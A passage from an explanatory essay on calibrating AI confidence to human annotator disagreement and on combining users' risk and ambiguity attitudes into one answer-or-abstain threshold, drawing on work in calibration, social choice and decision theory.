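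entropy of the average = average entropy of the individuals + disagreement between them.

Disagreement here means the average, over people, of Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/p̄), where the sum runs over answers, pᵢ is a person's probability for an answer, and p̄ is the group's average probability for that answer. It equals the entropy of the group's average distribution minus the average of people's own entropies. This follows from writing the logarithm as log₂ pᵢ − log₂ p̄. The first term gives minus each person's entropy. In the second, averaging over people replaces pᵢ with p̄, which gives the entropy of the average distribution.

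| Ten people's probabilities | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five at 80%, five at 20% | 50% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Five at 100%, five at 0% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

More context might settle the matter for ten undecided people, but it is less likely to help two camps that have already made up their minds. A system that reports 50% in both cases hides this difference.

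Most datasets record one label per person and no confidence, so they can't be used to separate disagreement between people from each person's own uncertainty. Each label is treated as if the person were certain, and all the entropy is counted as disagreement. If ten undecided people each pick one of two answers at random, they may well split five to five, just as two confident camps of five would. To tell these groups apart, a developer has to ask people how sure they are.

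### Vague sources and conflicting ones

People react differently to different sets of estimates, even when the average is the same. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, asked 61 engineering students in Paris to imagine that they might lose €1,000 and that two experts had estimated the risk. They then looked for the sure loss that each student found just as bad as facing that risk.

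| What the experts say | Midpoint | Average sure loss judged equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 10% | 10% | €146 |
| Both say somewhere from 0% to 20% | 10% | €221 |
| One says 0%, the other says 20% | 10% | €102 |

The students found the gamble worst when both experts were vague and least bad when the experts contradicted each other. They treated the vague 10% like a known 19% risk and the conflicting 10% like a known 6% risk. A logarithmic pool of the two conflicting estimates would be 0%, because one expert ruled out the loss, so the students' 6% fell between the results of the two pooling rules.

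Baillon and colleagues suggest that people give extra weight to experts who sound certain, because an expert who says 0% appears to know something, while one who says 20% admits doubt. To test this, they ran a second experiment in Rotterdam, with 61 usable participants, and also asked people directly for their best estimate of the probability. When one expert said 80% and the other 100%, the average estimate was 91%, one point above the midpoint. This shift was statistically reliable but tiny, and there was no detectable shift at the low end. In the same experiment, people treated conflicting estimates of 10% and 90% about the same as known odds. The reaction to vagueness held up in both experiments, with people treating a vague 10% like 16% or more and a vague 90% like 86%. This is the likelihood insensitivity that the Dutch surveys found for stock-market bets. All the losses were imaginary,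 and the participants were students.

The entropy identity wouldn't detect this kind of vagueness. Someone who gives a fair coin exactly a 50% chance of heads has a high-entropy forecast but no doubt about the odds, whereas the vague experts couldn't name a single figure. A system that draws on several sources could therefore report the pooled number along with whether the sources are vague or disagree.

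The extra weight for certainty would also give sources a reason to exaggerate, as Baillon and colleagues point out. Pooling rules create the same incentive. If one expert believes 80% and another says 50%, their average is 65%. The first expert can raise it to 75% by claiming to be certain, and under the logarithmic pool the same claim would raise the result to 100%.

### Calibrating to a majority that isn't the truth

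When researchers have no outcome to check a model against, they often have several annotators label each item and treat the most common label as correct. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this can penalize a model for accurately representing the annotators' disagreement.

A model could predict exactly how annotators will split and still fail a calibration test. If 60 out of 100 annotators would choose "yes", it reports 60%. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, and the test rates it as badly underconfident because its reported confidence is lower. To pass, the model would have to report 100% even for items that divide people.

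Baan and colleagues measured the effect on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its makers chose borderline cases, on which no more than three of five earlier annotators had agreed. The standard measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The language model RoBERTa had an error of 0.14, while the imaginary model that reported the exact vote shares had 0.25. (That model is always "right" here, so an error of 0.25 means the average majority was about 75%.)

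The usual remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 makes the model less confident. This cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the annotators' vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

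Baan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring that distance for every item. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep the standard measure but compare the model's confidence with the label of a randomly chosen annotator, so a reported 70% is correct if such an annotator would agree 70% of the time.

Their simplest example has three clusters of points. Annotators agree about two of the clusters and split 70–30 over the third, so the majority label there is always the same. Fitting a temperature to majority labels reduced the error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against the labels of randomly chosen annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%. The model's top answer in the third cluster matched the majority label every time, so the fit raised the model's confidence.

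On real data, temperature scaling with majority labels did improve the models, because they had started out far too confident. It just stopped too early. These are the errors against random annotators, for photographs with about 51 labels each (CIFAR-10H) and for sentence pairs with 100:

| Data and model | No correction | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from all labels | Temperature from one random label per item |
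|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% | 1.45% |
| Photographs, ViT-B/16 | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.85% | 0.81% |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% | 2.82% |
| Sentence pairs, DeBERTa-v3 | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.45% | 3.20% |

Using one randomly chosen label per item worked as well as using all of them. If annotators split 60–40 on many similar items and we keep one random label for each, about 60% of those labels will go one way and 40% the other, so the dataset as a whole preserves the split. Keeping the majority label for each item would turn it into 100–0. Collecting one label per item is cheaper, and it works as long as the developer picks the annotator at random and only needs to fit a few parameters for the whole system.

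Baan and colleagues' objection still applies to this measure. Suppose annotators split 90–10 on half the items and 50–50 on the other half, and a model reports 70% confidence in its answer to every item. Randomly chosen annotators agree with its answers 70% of the time overall, so its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is off by 20 points on every item.

Tao and colleagues call a randomly chosen annotator's label the "true label", which is reasonable for an ambiguous sentence but not for a disease. They also tested two sets of skin images with simulated annotators. In one set, if the consensus was melanoma, each simulated dermatologist had a 73% chance of saying so. A model that matched these dermatologists would report 73% for such images even if all the images really showed melanomas. The patient wants to know the chance of cancer, and calibrating a model to that requires biopsy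 results.

### What models learn from soft labels

A soft label gives a probability to each answer, usually the share of annotators who chose it. Developers can use soft labels to train a model from the start, and also to correct its confidence afterwards. Part of the benefit might come just from asking more people, which also corrects mistaken labels.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They showed images of digits to 480 people, about six per image, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. Some images were ordinary handwriting, and others were computer-made blends of two digits that came with probabilities generated by another model. The new answers changed the most popular label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the blends.

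They then trained small image models on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. For blends that divided people, the best of these models gained 4.4 percentage points in accuracy from the new majority labels and another 4.4 from the soft labels. For blends on which people agreed, most of the gain came from correcting the labels, which added 14.8 points, while the soft labels added another 4.0. So some of the improvement that earlier studies credited to soft labels may have come from fixing errors.

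The benefit for confidence was clearer. On handwritten digits that people disagreed about, this model's divergence from the human answers was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with the new majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels (lower is better). The computer-generated probabilities were a poor substitute, because models trained on them were hardly less confident on the blends that made people unsure. But these were small networks reading digits, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming the same results for language or medicine.

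*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) studied a messier task, in which five people rated the severity of each of 9,553 bullying comments on Instagram. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers scored models with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each rating and the share of annotators who chose it. Even a perfect model couldn't score zero, because five labels are only a sample of what people think. The researchers estimated from simulations that the best achievable score was about 0.069.

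| How the researchers trained and corrected the model | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, no correction | 0.294 | 0% |
| Majority labels, then a temperature from majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Majority labels, then a richer correction from majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Majority labels, then a 12-number correction from soft labels | 0.144 | 67% |
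| Soft labels, then the same 12-number correction | 0.137 | 70% |

Half of the possible improvement came from making an overconfident model less confident, without any information about how people's labels were divided. Soft labels added less, and retraining on them added very little. On two other datasets, about irony and abuse, the 12-number correction did no better than temperature scaling. Most of these differences would not have shown up in accuracy, because the models in the table picked the majority label almost equally often.

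The dataset may understate how divided people were. Bisharat and colleagues left out 1,757 comments that had no single most common severity level, and they set aside individual votes of "not cyberbullying". A comment that three people rated mild and two rated "not cyberbullying" would therefore count as 100% mild.

The model matched people's disagreement better on average, but it still couldn't reliably identify which comments would divide them. Given one contested comment and one clear comment chosen at random, it was more uncertain about the contested one only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A platform could trust such a model's estimate of overall disagreement, but not its warning about a particular comment.

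The irony dataset also recorded the annotators' gender, and the majority answers of men and women differed on 26% of the items. The model predicts one distribution per comment, which can't match both groups when they disagree. Training on soft labels brought it closer to both groups, but it still fitted women worse than men, by 0.038 on the Brier score, compared with 0.037 after a correction to majority training.

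### Why matching people's answers sets no threshold

Suppose a system matched its annotators perfectly, so that if it rated a joke "70% offensive", 70% of people like them would call the joke offensive. A comedian could use this figure to predict an audience's reaction, and a moderator could see that a sizeable minority disagrees. But the figure wouldn't show whether the system should call the joke offensive, decline to judge it or pass it to a human.

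Ana, Ben and Chloe could label every joke identically and still have thresholds of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. Labels record what people think the answer is, not how bad they think a wrong answer would be. If all the annotators thought errors were nine times as bad but chose the same labels, the soft labels would be the same, so no method that uses only the labels can recover the threshold.

Systems that abstain based on annotators' disagreement need a cut-off that the disagreement itself doesn't supply. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that estimates how a crowd would label a text and abstains if the model's own probabilities are too far from that estimate. Khurana and colleagues varied the cut-off to see how accuracy changed with the share of texts the model answered, but they didn't ask the annotators what the cut-off should be. Distance from the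 crowd also doesn't measure doubt. If the crowd and the model are both split 50–50, the distance is zero and the system answers, so they also tried a version that takes the model's own uncertainty into account.

Bisharat and colleagues tested a similar use of disagreement by sending the hardest comments to human moderators. When 30% of comments went to humans, even choosing them by exactly how much the annotators disagreed worked no better than choosing them by the model's own confidence. The 30% is again not based on the annotators' answers, but on how much human review a platform might be able to provide.

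It is also unclear which probability a user should compare with their threshold. The pooled 70% is the chance that a random annotator agrees with the answer, but Chloe may care about the chance that she would agree. If she usually sides with the minority on jokes, that chance could be 30% or less, and the system would give her answers she considers wrong even if it matched the annotators' pooled judgments well.

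Annotators' caution can also affect the probabilities. Pavlovic and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores differences in how readily people click "unsure". Suppose two annotators think an image is 90% likely to be a 7 and 10% likely to be a 1. The bolder one clicks "yes" for 7 and "no" for everything else, which counts as 100% for 7. The more cautious one also clicks "unsure" for 1. Because "unsure" is worth half a "yes", that counts as only 67% for 7. A group of cautious annotators would therefore produce a less confident system than a group of bold ones with the same beliefs. If the developer then set a high threshold because users are cautious, the system would count caution twice.

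## Combining attitudes into one threshold

A developer can't tell from labels how cautious a system should be, so they have to ask users for their thresholds and then combine them. In the simplest case, everyone accepts the system's stated confidence, and Ana, Ben and Chloe differ only in their answer thresholds, which are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90.

### Adding up utilities

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights in the sum of the users' utilities, so the developer has to choose them. Even with equal weights, which seem fair, the threshold depends on how the developer scales each user's utilities.

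Suppose a right answer counts as 1 for everyone, a wrong answer as 0, and no answer as the user's own t. Answering is then worth 3p in total to the three users, and abstaining is worth 0.50 + 0.75 + 0.90 = 2.15. The system should answer when p is above 2.15/3, or about 0.72.

If abstaining scores 0 and a right answer scores 1 for each person, a wrong answer scores −1 for Ana, −3 for Ben and −9 for Chloe. The total expected score for answering is then 3p − 13(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 13/16, or about 0.81.

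A developer could equally well score abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. To keep the users' thresholds the same, a right answer must be worth 1 to Ana, 1/3 to Ben and 1/9 to Chloe. The total is then positive when p is above about 0.68.

Each user would make the same choices on all three scales, but what the system does depends on the scale. The system would give the cough medicine answer, which has a 70% chance of being correct, only on the last scale. If the chance were 80%, it would abstain only on the scale that gives a threshold of 0.81.

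The reason is that each scale gives the users different weights. On any of them, user i gains kᵢ(p − tᵢ) from an answer rather than none, where kᵢ is the distance between a right and a wrong answer on that user's scale. Adding these gains up gives a group threshold of

T = (k₁t₁ + k₂t₂ + k₃t₃) / (k₁ + k₂ + k₃),

which is an average of the users' thresholds weighted by k.

| What the scale fixes for everyone | Weight on Ana, Ben and Chloe | Group threshold | Group threshold if Chloe's were 0.99 |
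|---|---|---|---|
| Right = 1, wrong = 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| No answer = 0, right = 1 | 12.5%, 25%, 62.5% | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| No answer = 0, wrong = −1 | 45%, 30%, 25% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The last column shows that if Chloe became stricter, the group's threshold would hardly move on one scale, but she would almost determine it on another.

Each scale assumes something about who has more to gain or lose. If one scale sets the benefit of a right answer to 1 for everybody, an error must hurt Chloe nine times as much as Ana, perhaps because Chloe has a heart condition. If the scale instead sets the harm of an error to 1 for everybody, a right answer must help Ana nine times as much as Chloe, perhaps because Chloe can simply phone her doctor. Chloe's threshold of 0.90 is consistent with both explanations.

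More questions about gambles wouldn't show which story is true, because multiplying all of Chloe's utilities by ten wouldn't change her choice between any two gambles. Danan and colleagues state formally that choices determine a person's utilities except for the zero and the unit of the scale, and that the weights in Harsanyi's sum have definite values only after somebody has chosen specific utilities for each person. Money isn't a reliable common unit, because a rich user may pay more than a poor one to avoid the same harm.

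Companies face this problem when they try to act on their shareholders' attitudes to risk. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, considers the necessary comparisons between people too difficult to make in practice, and so proposes only that a company's level of caution should fall between those its least and most cautious shareholders would like. This doesn't narrow the range for the three users, because the Pareto principle already limits the threshold to between 0.50 and 0.90.

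A developer can run into the scaling problem without mentioning utility. A developer who asks users for their thresholds and averages the replies gets 0.72. Asking the same users how bad an error is compared with the benefit of a right answer gives an average L of 4.33, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.81.

### The median user

The median avoids these problems because it uses only the order of the users' thresholds. The median threshold is 0.75, and the median L is 3, which corresponds to the same threshold.

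A majority also supports it. Suppose the system receives questions at every level of confidence. If the developer raises its threshold T a little, the system stops answering questions on which its confidence is about T. Ben welcomes this change if T is below 0.75 but not if T is above it. Let f(p) be the share of questions on which the system has confidence p. Ben's total gain from the system's answers is the integral of (p − 0.75)f(p) from T to 1. Its derivative with respect to T is (0.75 − T)f(T), so his gain rises until T reaches 0.75 and then falls.

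Each user has one favourite setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. This holds for any mix of questions, and rescaling a user's utilities doesn't change their favourite setting.

Ben and Chloe both prefer 0.75 to any lower threshold, and Ana and Ben both prefer it to any higher one, so 0.75 wins a majority vote against every alternative. An option that does this is called a Condorcet winner. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with showing in 1948 that the median of the declared peaks is always a Condorcet winner when preferences are single-peaked. With an even number of voters, any setting between the two middle peaks at least ties with every alternative. Combining attitudes is therefore easy for anyone who accepts majority rule, provided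 the odds are known and preferences are single-peaked.

Some people will not accept the median here because it ignores how strongly people feel. If Chloe's threshold rose to 0.99 because she had learned of a fatal interaction, the median would stay at 0.75. The median can also jump when a population is polarized. If 51% of users want 0.50 and 49% want 0.90, the median is 0.50, but it becomes 0.90 if 2% of users switch from 0.50 to 0.90. The same switch would move the average by less than 0.01.

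### Rules that don't reward exaggeration

When users know that their replies will set the system's threshold, the median also gives them less reason to misstate their views than an average does. Ana's threshold is 0.50, and the average of the three is 0.72. If she claims a threshold of 0, the average falls to 0.55, close to what she wants. Chloe has reason to overstate hers. With the median, Ana's claim of 0 changes nothing because she is already below the middle value of 0.75. She could move the result only by claiming more than 0.75, which would push it further from 0.50.

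A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting. The paid bets in the Dutch surveys encouraged honesty because each answer affected only the respondent's own prize. That incentive weakens if respondents know that their answers will also help set the threshold for a system they use.

A theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that when people can have any preferences over three or more options, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships and rules under which at most two of the options can ever win. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) shows that other strategy-proof rules exist when preferences have a single peak. It considers rules that use only people's peaks, treat everyone alike and never choose a setting when everyone prefers another. The strategy-proof rules of this kind all take the median of the users' ballots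 and some fixed ballots that the developer adds. The number of fixed ballots is one fewer than the number of users.

With three users there are two fixed ballots. If one is at 0 and the other at 1, they cancel out, and the result is the ordinary median of 0.75. If both are at 0.80, the result defaults to 0.80 and changes only if all three users are above it or all three are below it. If both are at 1, the result is 0.90, the threshold of the most cautious user.

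In a larger population, a developer can produce any percentile of the users' thresholds by adding enough fixed ballots at 0 and 1 before taking the median. Strategy-proofness is therefore not a reason to prefer the median to other percentiles. A developer can choose the 90th percentile without giving anyone an incentive to exaggerate, but needs some reason to favour cautious users over bold ones.

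Even more rules are strategy-proof if each user minds a threshold that is 0.1 too high exactly as much as one that is 0.1 too low. This would be true if the system's confidence levels were spread evenly, because a user's loss would then be proportional to (T − t)². Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness*, prove that the additional rules include median rules with certain jumps added. An average is still not strategy-proof, since Ana would still gain from claiming 0.

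All of these results fail if users' preferences have more than one peak. Suppose Chloe stops checking the system's answers only if its threshold is 0.90. At any lower setting she checks every answer and would rather have more of them, so she ranks 0.90 first, 0.50 second and 0.75 last. Ana still ranks 0.50 first, 0.75 second and 0.90 last, and Ben ranks 0.75 first, 0.90 second and 0.50 last. Ana and Chloe prefer 0.50 to 0.75, Ana and Ben prefer 0.75 to 0.90, and Ben and Chloe prefer 0.90 to 0.50, so every setting loses a majority vote to another. Before relying on the median, a developer should therefore ask users about several settings, not just their favourite.

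### When the evidence is thin

So far the system has reported a single number. If the evidence is thin, it may report a range with midpoint m and half-width h. A range of 55% to 85%, for example, has a midpoint of 70% and a half-width of 15 points. Under the Hurwicz rule, a user who puts weight α on the worst case then wants the answer when

m > t + (2α − 1)h.

The right-hand side is the user's threshold for the midpoint. It increases with h for people who dislike ambiguity and decreases with h for people who like it.

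The next example has three new users. Gita doesn't much mind errors but looks only at the worst case (t = 0.4, α = 1). Hugo (t = 0.5) and Ines (t = 0.6) are both neutral towards ambiguity (α = 0.5).

| Half-width h | Gita | Hugo | Ines | Median of their thresholds | Threshold from the median t and median α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
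| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Gita is the boldest of the three when the odds are known and the most cautious when they are vague. The median user therefore changes from Hugo to Gita to Ines as the range widens. A developer who takes the median of each parameter separately gets Hugo's values, t = 0.5 and α = 0.5, so the system never becomes more cautious, however wide the range.

Suppose the range is 25% to 85%, so that m is 0.55 and h is 0.30. Gita and Ines want the system to abstain, but a system that uses the separate medians gives an answer. If there are 50 users like Gita, 50 like Ines and one like Hugo, both medians are still 0.5, so the system gives an answer that 100 of its 101 users don't want.

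When the number of users is odd, the system's threshold always lies within the range of its users' thresholds. This is because at least one user has a t and an α that are both at or below the medians, and at least one has a t and an α that are both at or above them.

Separate medians also restore the incentive to misreport. If Gita claims a t of 0.6, the median t becomes 0.6, and so does the system's threshold. That suits her whenever h is 0.30, because she then wants a threshold of 0.70. If most of her questions have thin evidence, she can make up for being outvoted on ambiguity by lying about how much she minds errors.

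*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) covers groups that choose several settings at once, provided that each person's preferences are separable. Preferences are separable when a person's favourite value for one setting doesn't depend on the values chosen for the others. Thresholds for medical and legal questions would probably meet this condition. But t and α do not, because a user who can't get the α they want may prefer a different t.

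The better method is to calculate each user's threshold at each width and take the median across users. This follows the majority at every width, and Gita has no reason to lie about either parameter, since honest values give her the best vote at each width. But it leaves the group without a fixed α. In the example, the group's threshold stays at 0.50 until h reaches 0.10, climbs to 0.60 at h = 0.20, and stays there, whereas a Hurwicz rule with a fixed t and α would give a straight line. The developer can still store the thresholds in a table, but can't summarize them as a single level of ambiguity aversion.

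Averages don't have this difficulty, because the formula is linear in t and α. The average t is 0.5 and the average α is 2/3, which gives a threshold of 0.5 + h/3. This equals the average of the users' own thresholds at every width, and at the three widths in the table it also happens to equal their median. However, averaging gives users a reason to exaggerate both t and α.

### Limits on the group's α

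Although people's sensitivity to ambiguity is part of what makes the impossibility theorems so severe, Danan and colleagues show that a group can still base its α on its members' α values. They use a condition that allows people to disagree about the probabilities and about how to treat them.

Suppose Ana thinks an answer is 55% to 85% likely to be right, Ben thinks 40% to 70%, and the group uses 55% to 70%. Each range can be averaged into a single known chance by putting any weight λ between 0 and 1 on its lower end and the rest on its upper end. With λ = 0.6, this gives 67% for Ana, 52% for Ben and 61% for the group. If Ana likes the uncertain answer at least as much as one with a known 67% chance of being right, and Ben likes it at least as much as one with a known 52% chance, then the group must like it at least as much as one with a known 61% chance. The condition also applies in reverse,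 so if Ana and Ben each like the answer with the known chance at least as much as the uncertain one, the group must too.

A person is indifferent between the uncertain answer and the known odds when λ equals their α. At a higher λ the known odds are worse, so the person prefers the uncertain answer. If λ is at least as high as everyone's α, everyone finds the uncertain answer at least as good as the known odds, and the group must too. The group's α therefore can't be above the highest individual α. By the same argument, it can't be below the lowest. These limits don't depend on the α of anyone who is sure of a single probability for that answer, because α makes no difference to their preference.

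This result is modest, as Danan and colleagues acknowledge by calling their condition "elementary". For Gita, Hugo and Ines, it requires the group's α to be between 0.5 and 1, which allows the average, the median and Gita's own extreme. The α can also differ between options. If we take the group's t to be 0.50, the medians taken separately at each width imply an α of 0.5 for narrow ranges, 0.75 at h = 0.20 and 2/3 at h = 0.30, all of which are allowed.

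The condition also has less authority than the ordinary Pareto principle. Ana and Ben treat vague odds the same way, but they don't agree on any single choice, since she compares the answer with 67% and he compares it with 52%. Someone who thinks a group should defer to its members' wishes, but not to their habits of reasoning, could reject the condition. The condition is attractive because it works separately from beliefs and values. A developer could base the range of probabilities entirely on medical evidence and still let users determine how cautiously the system treats that range.

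### Groups that divide their gains and losses

Economists have a precise rule for combining attitudes to risk in one setting. In 1968, Robert Wilson studied syndicates, groups whose members take a gamble together and divide the proceeds. His rule uses risk tolerance, the reciprocal of risk aversion. Smith explains that a person's risk tolerance is roughly the largest amount r for which they would accept an even chance of winning r or losing r/2.

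A person with exponential utility, −e^(−ax), has the same risk aversion a however rich they become. If three such people have aversions of 1, 2 and 4 per thousand euros, their risk tolerances (1/a) are €1,000, €500 and €250. Wilson's rule is that tolerances add up when a group divides its risks efficiently, so this group has a tolerance of €1,750. Its risk aversion per head is 3/1.75, or about 1.71, well below the individual average of 2.33.

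The group can be bolder than its average member because its least cautious members take most of the risk. With exponential utilities, it is efficient for each member to take a share of the risk proportional to their risk tolerance. Suppose the group can take an even chance of winning €3,000 or losing €1,000.

| Risk aversion | Risk tolerance | Accepts a one-third share? | Efficient share | Accepts the efficient share? |
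|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,000 | Yes | 57% | Yes |
| 2 | €500 | No | 29% | Yes |
| 4 | €250 | No | 14% | Yes |

Two of the three would vote against the gamble with equal shares, but all three want it with efficient shares. Multiplying each person's aversion by their efficient share gives the same number for all three, 0.57, so they agree about every gamble the group might take. None of this requires comparing one person's utilities with another's.

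For other kinds of utility, the agreement is only approximate. In Smith's example, three shareholders with different utilities each own a third of a company and consider an even chance of $5 million or nothing. They would want the company to value it at $1.99 million, $2.20 million and $2.18 million. After they trade shares until nobody wants to trade further, all three figures are within $2,000 of $2.147 million. Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues (1986), in *Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty*, find that a single imaginary investor whose risk tolerance is the sum of the group's matches the group's behaviour exactly if everyone has exponential utility, and closely for small risks otherwise. If risk aversion is instead defined relative to income, the imaginary investor's aversion is the harmonic mean of the members' aversions, weighted by income, so the rich count for more.

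Economists call such an imaginary person a representative agent, or representative consumer. *Representative consumer's risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules* (Hara, Huang and Kuzmics, 2007) shows that the representative's utility function may not belong to the same family as those of the people it represents. If each person has constant relative risk aversion but the levels differ, the representative becomes less risk-averse as the group grows richer, because the less risk-averse members then hold a larger share of the total.

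Spreading a risk across many people nearly removes it. Smith describes a shareholder with a risk tolerance of $100,000 who has invested $10,000 in a company worth $10 billion. She owns a millionth of the company, so she would want it to act as if its risk tolerance were $100 billion.

This is useful when a company's AI system makes decisions that affect only the company's money. Suppose a right decision on a refund saves €100 compared with passing the case to a human, and a wrong one costs €300. L is then 3 in money terms, and the threshold should be close to 0.75, whatever the shareholders' attitudes to risk. A manager who expected to be blamed for each mistake might prefer 0.90, but would be choosing that threshold for their own benefit.

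Most errors that AI systems make for separate users aren't like this. If Ana takes the cough medicine on bad advice and becomes ill, she can't pass a seventh of the illness to Chloe. Each user asks their own questions and bears the results, so the users aren't dividing the proceeds of one gamble. Gollier (2003), in *Collective Risk-Taking Decisions with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, calls efficient sharing the "crucial assumption" of his analysis, and notes that a group's attitude to risk depends on how it allocates the risk among its members. Insurance or compensation from the developer could spread the financial losses, but not the pain, the lost time or the embarrassment.

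If the users don't share risk, Wilson's rule loses its justification. Taking the harmonic mean of their three L values anyway would give about 2.1, and a threshold of 0.68. The scale that sets everyone's loss from an error at 1 gives the same result, but here it would rest on an assumption about people's stakes, not on any transfer of risk from Chloe to Ana.

### Sharing ambiguity

Groups can also share ambiguity, at least in theory. *Sharing Model Uncertainty* (Hara, Mukerji and colleagues, 2025) considers people who agree on how likely an economic boom or slump is, but differ in how much they dislike not knowing which they will get. An official committee later announces which one occurred, so people can make contracts that depend on it. The more ambiguity-averse people then hold a larger share of the economy's output in a slump and a smaller share in a boom.

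Under the paper's assumptions about people's utilities, the group's ambiguity aversion again comes from a harmonic mean. The calculation adds each person's relative ambiguity aversion to their relative risk aversion, which is the same for everyone. The group's ambiguity aversion is the harmonic mean of these sums, weighted by people's shares, minus the risk aversion. If two people with equal shares have a risk aversion of 1 and ambiguity aversions of 1 and 5, the harmonic mean of 2 and 6 is 3, so the group's ambiguity aversion is 2. The group's attitude can change even if each person's stays constant. If the less averse person's share rises to 70%, as it might in a boom, the group's ambiguity aversion falls to 1.5.

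A single ambiguity-averse member is enough to make the group somewhat ambiguity-averse, whereas with pure risk, one risk-neutral member could take on all the risk and make the whole group risk-neutral. This seems to support counting even a minority's ambiguity aversion, but the result describes people who trade with one another and requires that everyone eventually learn which set of odds applied. A user who gets one answer about a cough medicine may learn whether it was right, but not whether its chance of being right had been 55% or 85%.

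A group can even look averse to ambiguity when none of its members is. *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Norman, 2026) shows that when people maximize expected utility but disagree about probabilities, one ambiguity-averse representative can reproduce the prices and trading volume in their market. The basic result assumes that people can trade on every possible event and that total wealth is the same whatever happens. Norman adds an earlier stage, in which people choose how much to invest, to cover cases where total wealth is uncertain. The representative's aversion reflects the members' disagreement, so a developer who inferred users' attitudes from market prices could mistake differences in belief for caution.

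Ranking options by market price can lead a company to choose one its shareholders like less, even when everyone agrees on the odds. In Smith's example, the market price of an even chance of $5 million or nothing is only $1.80 million, because the price reflects what an additional share is worth to people who already hold some of the risk. A company that ranked its options by price would therefore choose a certain $2 million, although all three shareholders would rather take the gamble, which they value at almost $2.15 million.

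## Whose caution should count when acting for others

Averages, medians and rules for sharing risk all start from the attitudes of the people affected. But a developer often chooses for people who have never stated an attitude, much as a doctor does for an unconscious patient. Even when people's attitudes are known, philosophers disagree about whether someone choosing for them has to be as cautious as they are.

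*Taking risks on behalf of another* (Thoma, 2023) describes two treatments for a life-threatening condition. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by 2 years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. The risky treatment takes away fewer years on average, 1.8, but a patient who values every year equally could still sensibly prefer to lose 2 years for certain.

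Thoma distinguishes three views of which attitude to risk someone should use when they have to choose for a patient. On the first, they must defer to the patient's own attitude. On the second, they must use one particular attitude, such as neutrality or a high degree of caution, whatever the patient's is. On the third, they may use any reasonable attitude, including their own.

### Separating caution from values

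Deferring to someone's attitude to risk requires separating it from their values, which expected utility theory doesn't do. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses a theory that does, called risk-weighted expected utility (REU). It adds a risk function r to a person's utilities and probabilities. For a gamble with a worse outcome of utility u₁ and a better one of utility u₂, which has probability p,

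REU = u₁ + r(p) × (u₂ − u₁).

The person is sure of getting at least u₁, so it counts in full. The extra benefit of the better outcome counts only with weight r(p). If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of a benefit counts for only a quarter of that benefit. With more outcomes, ranked from worst to best, the formula adds one step at a time:

REU = u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

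Two patients who think a lost year is equally bad can still choose different treatments. A patient with r(p) = p² values the risky treatment at −18 + 0.9² × 18 = −3.42 years, which is worse than losing 2 years for certain, and so declines it. A risk-neutral patient values it at −1.8 years and takes it.

Buchak considers a wide range of risk functions rational, provided that r(0) = 0, r(1) = 1 and r never falls as p rises. She doesn't consider all of them reasonable. Someone who always stays at home because driving might cause an accident is consistent, but gives too much weight to the worst case.

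The theory can also be used to quantify the two possible reasons for Chloe's answer threshold of 0.90. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to her, a wrong answer 0, and no answer v. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth r(p), so she wants an answer when r(p) is greater than v. If she is neutral, r(p) = p, so v is 0.90 and, compared with no answer, an error is nine times as bad for her as a right answer is good. If r(p) = p², v is 0.81 and an error is only about four times as bad. To tell these cases apart, a developer would have to ask how good or bad the outcomes are without using gambles, as health economists often do with states of health.

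### Choosing for a stranger

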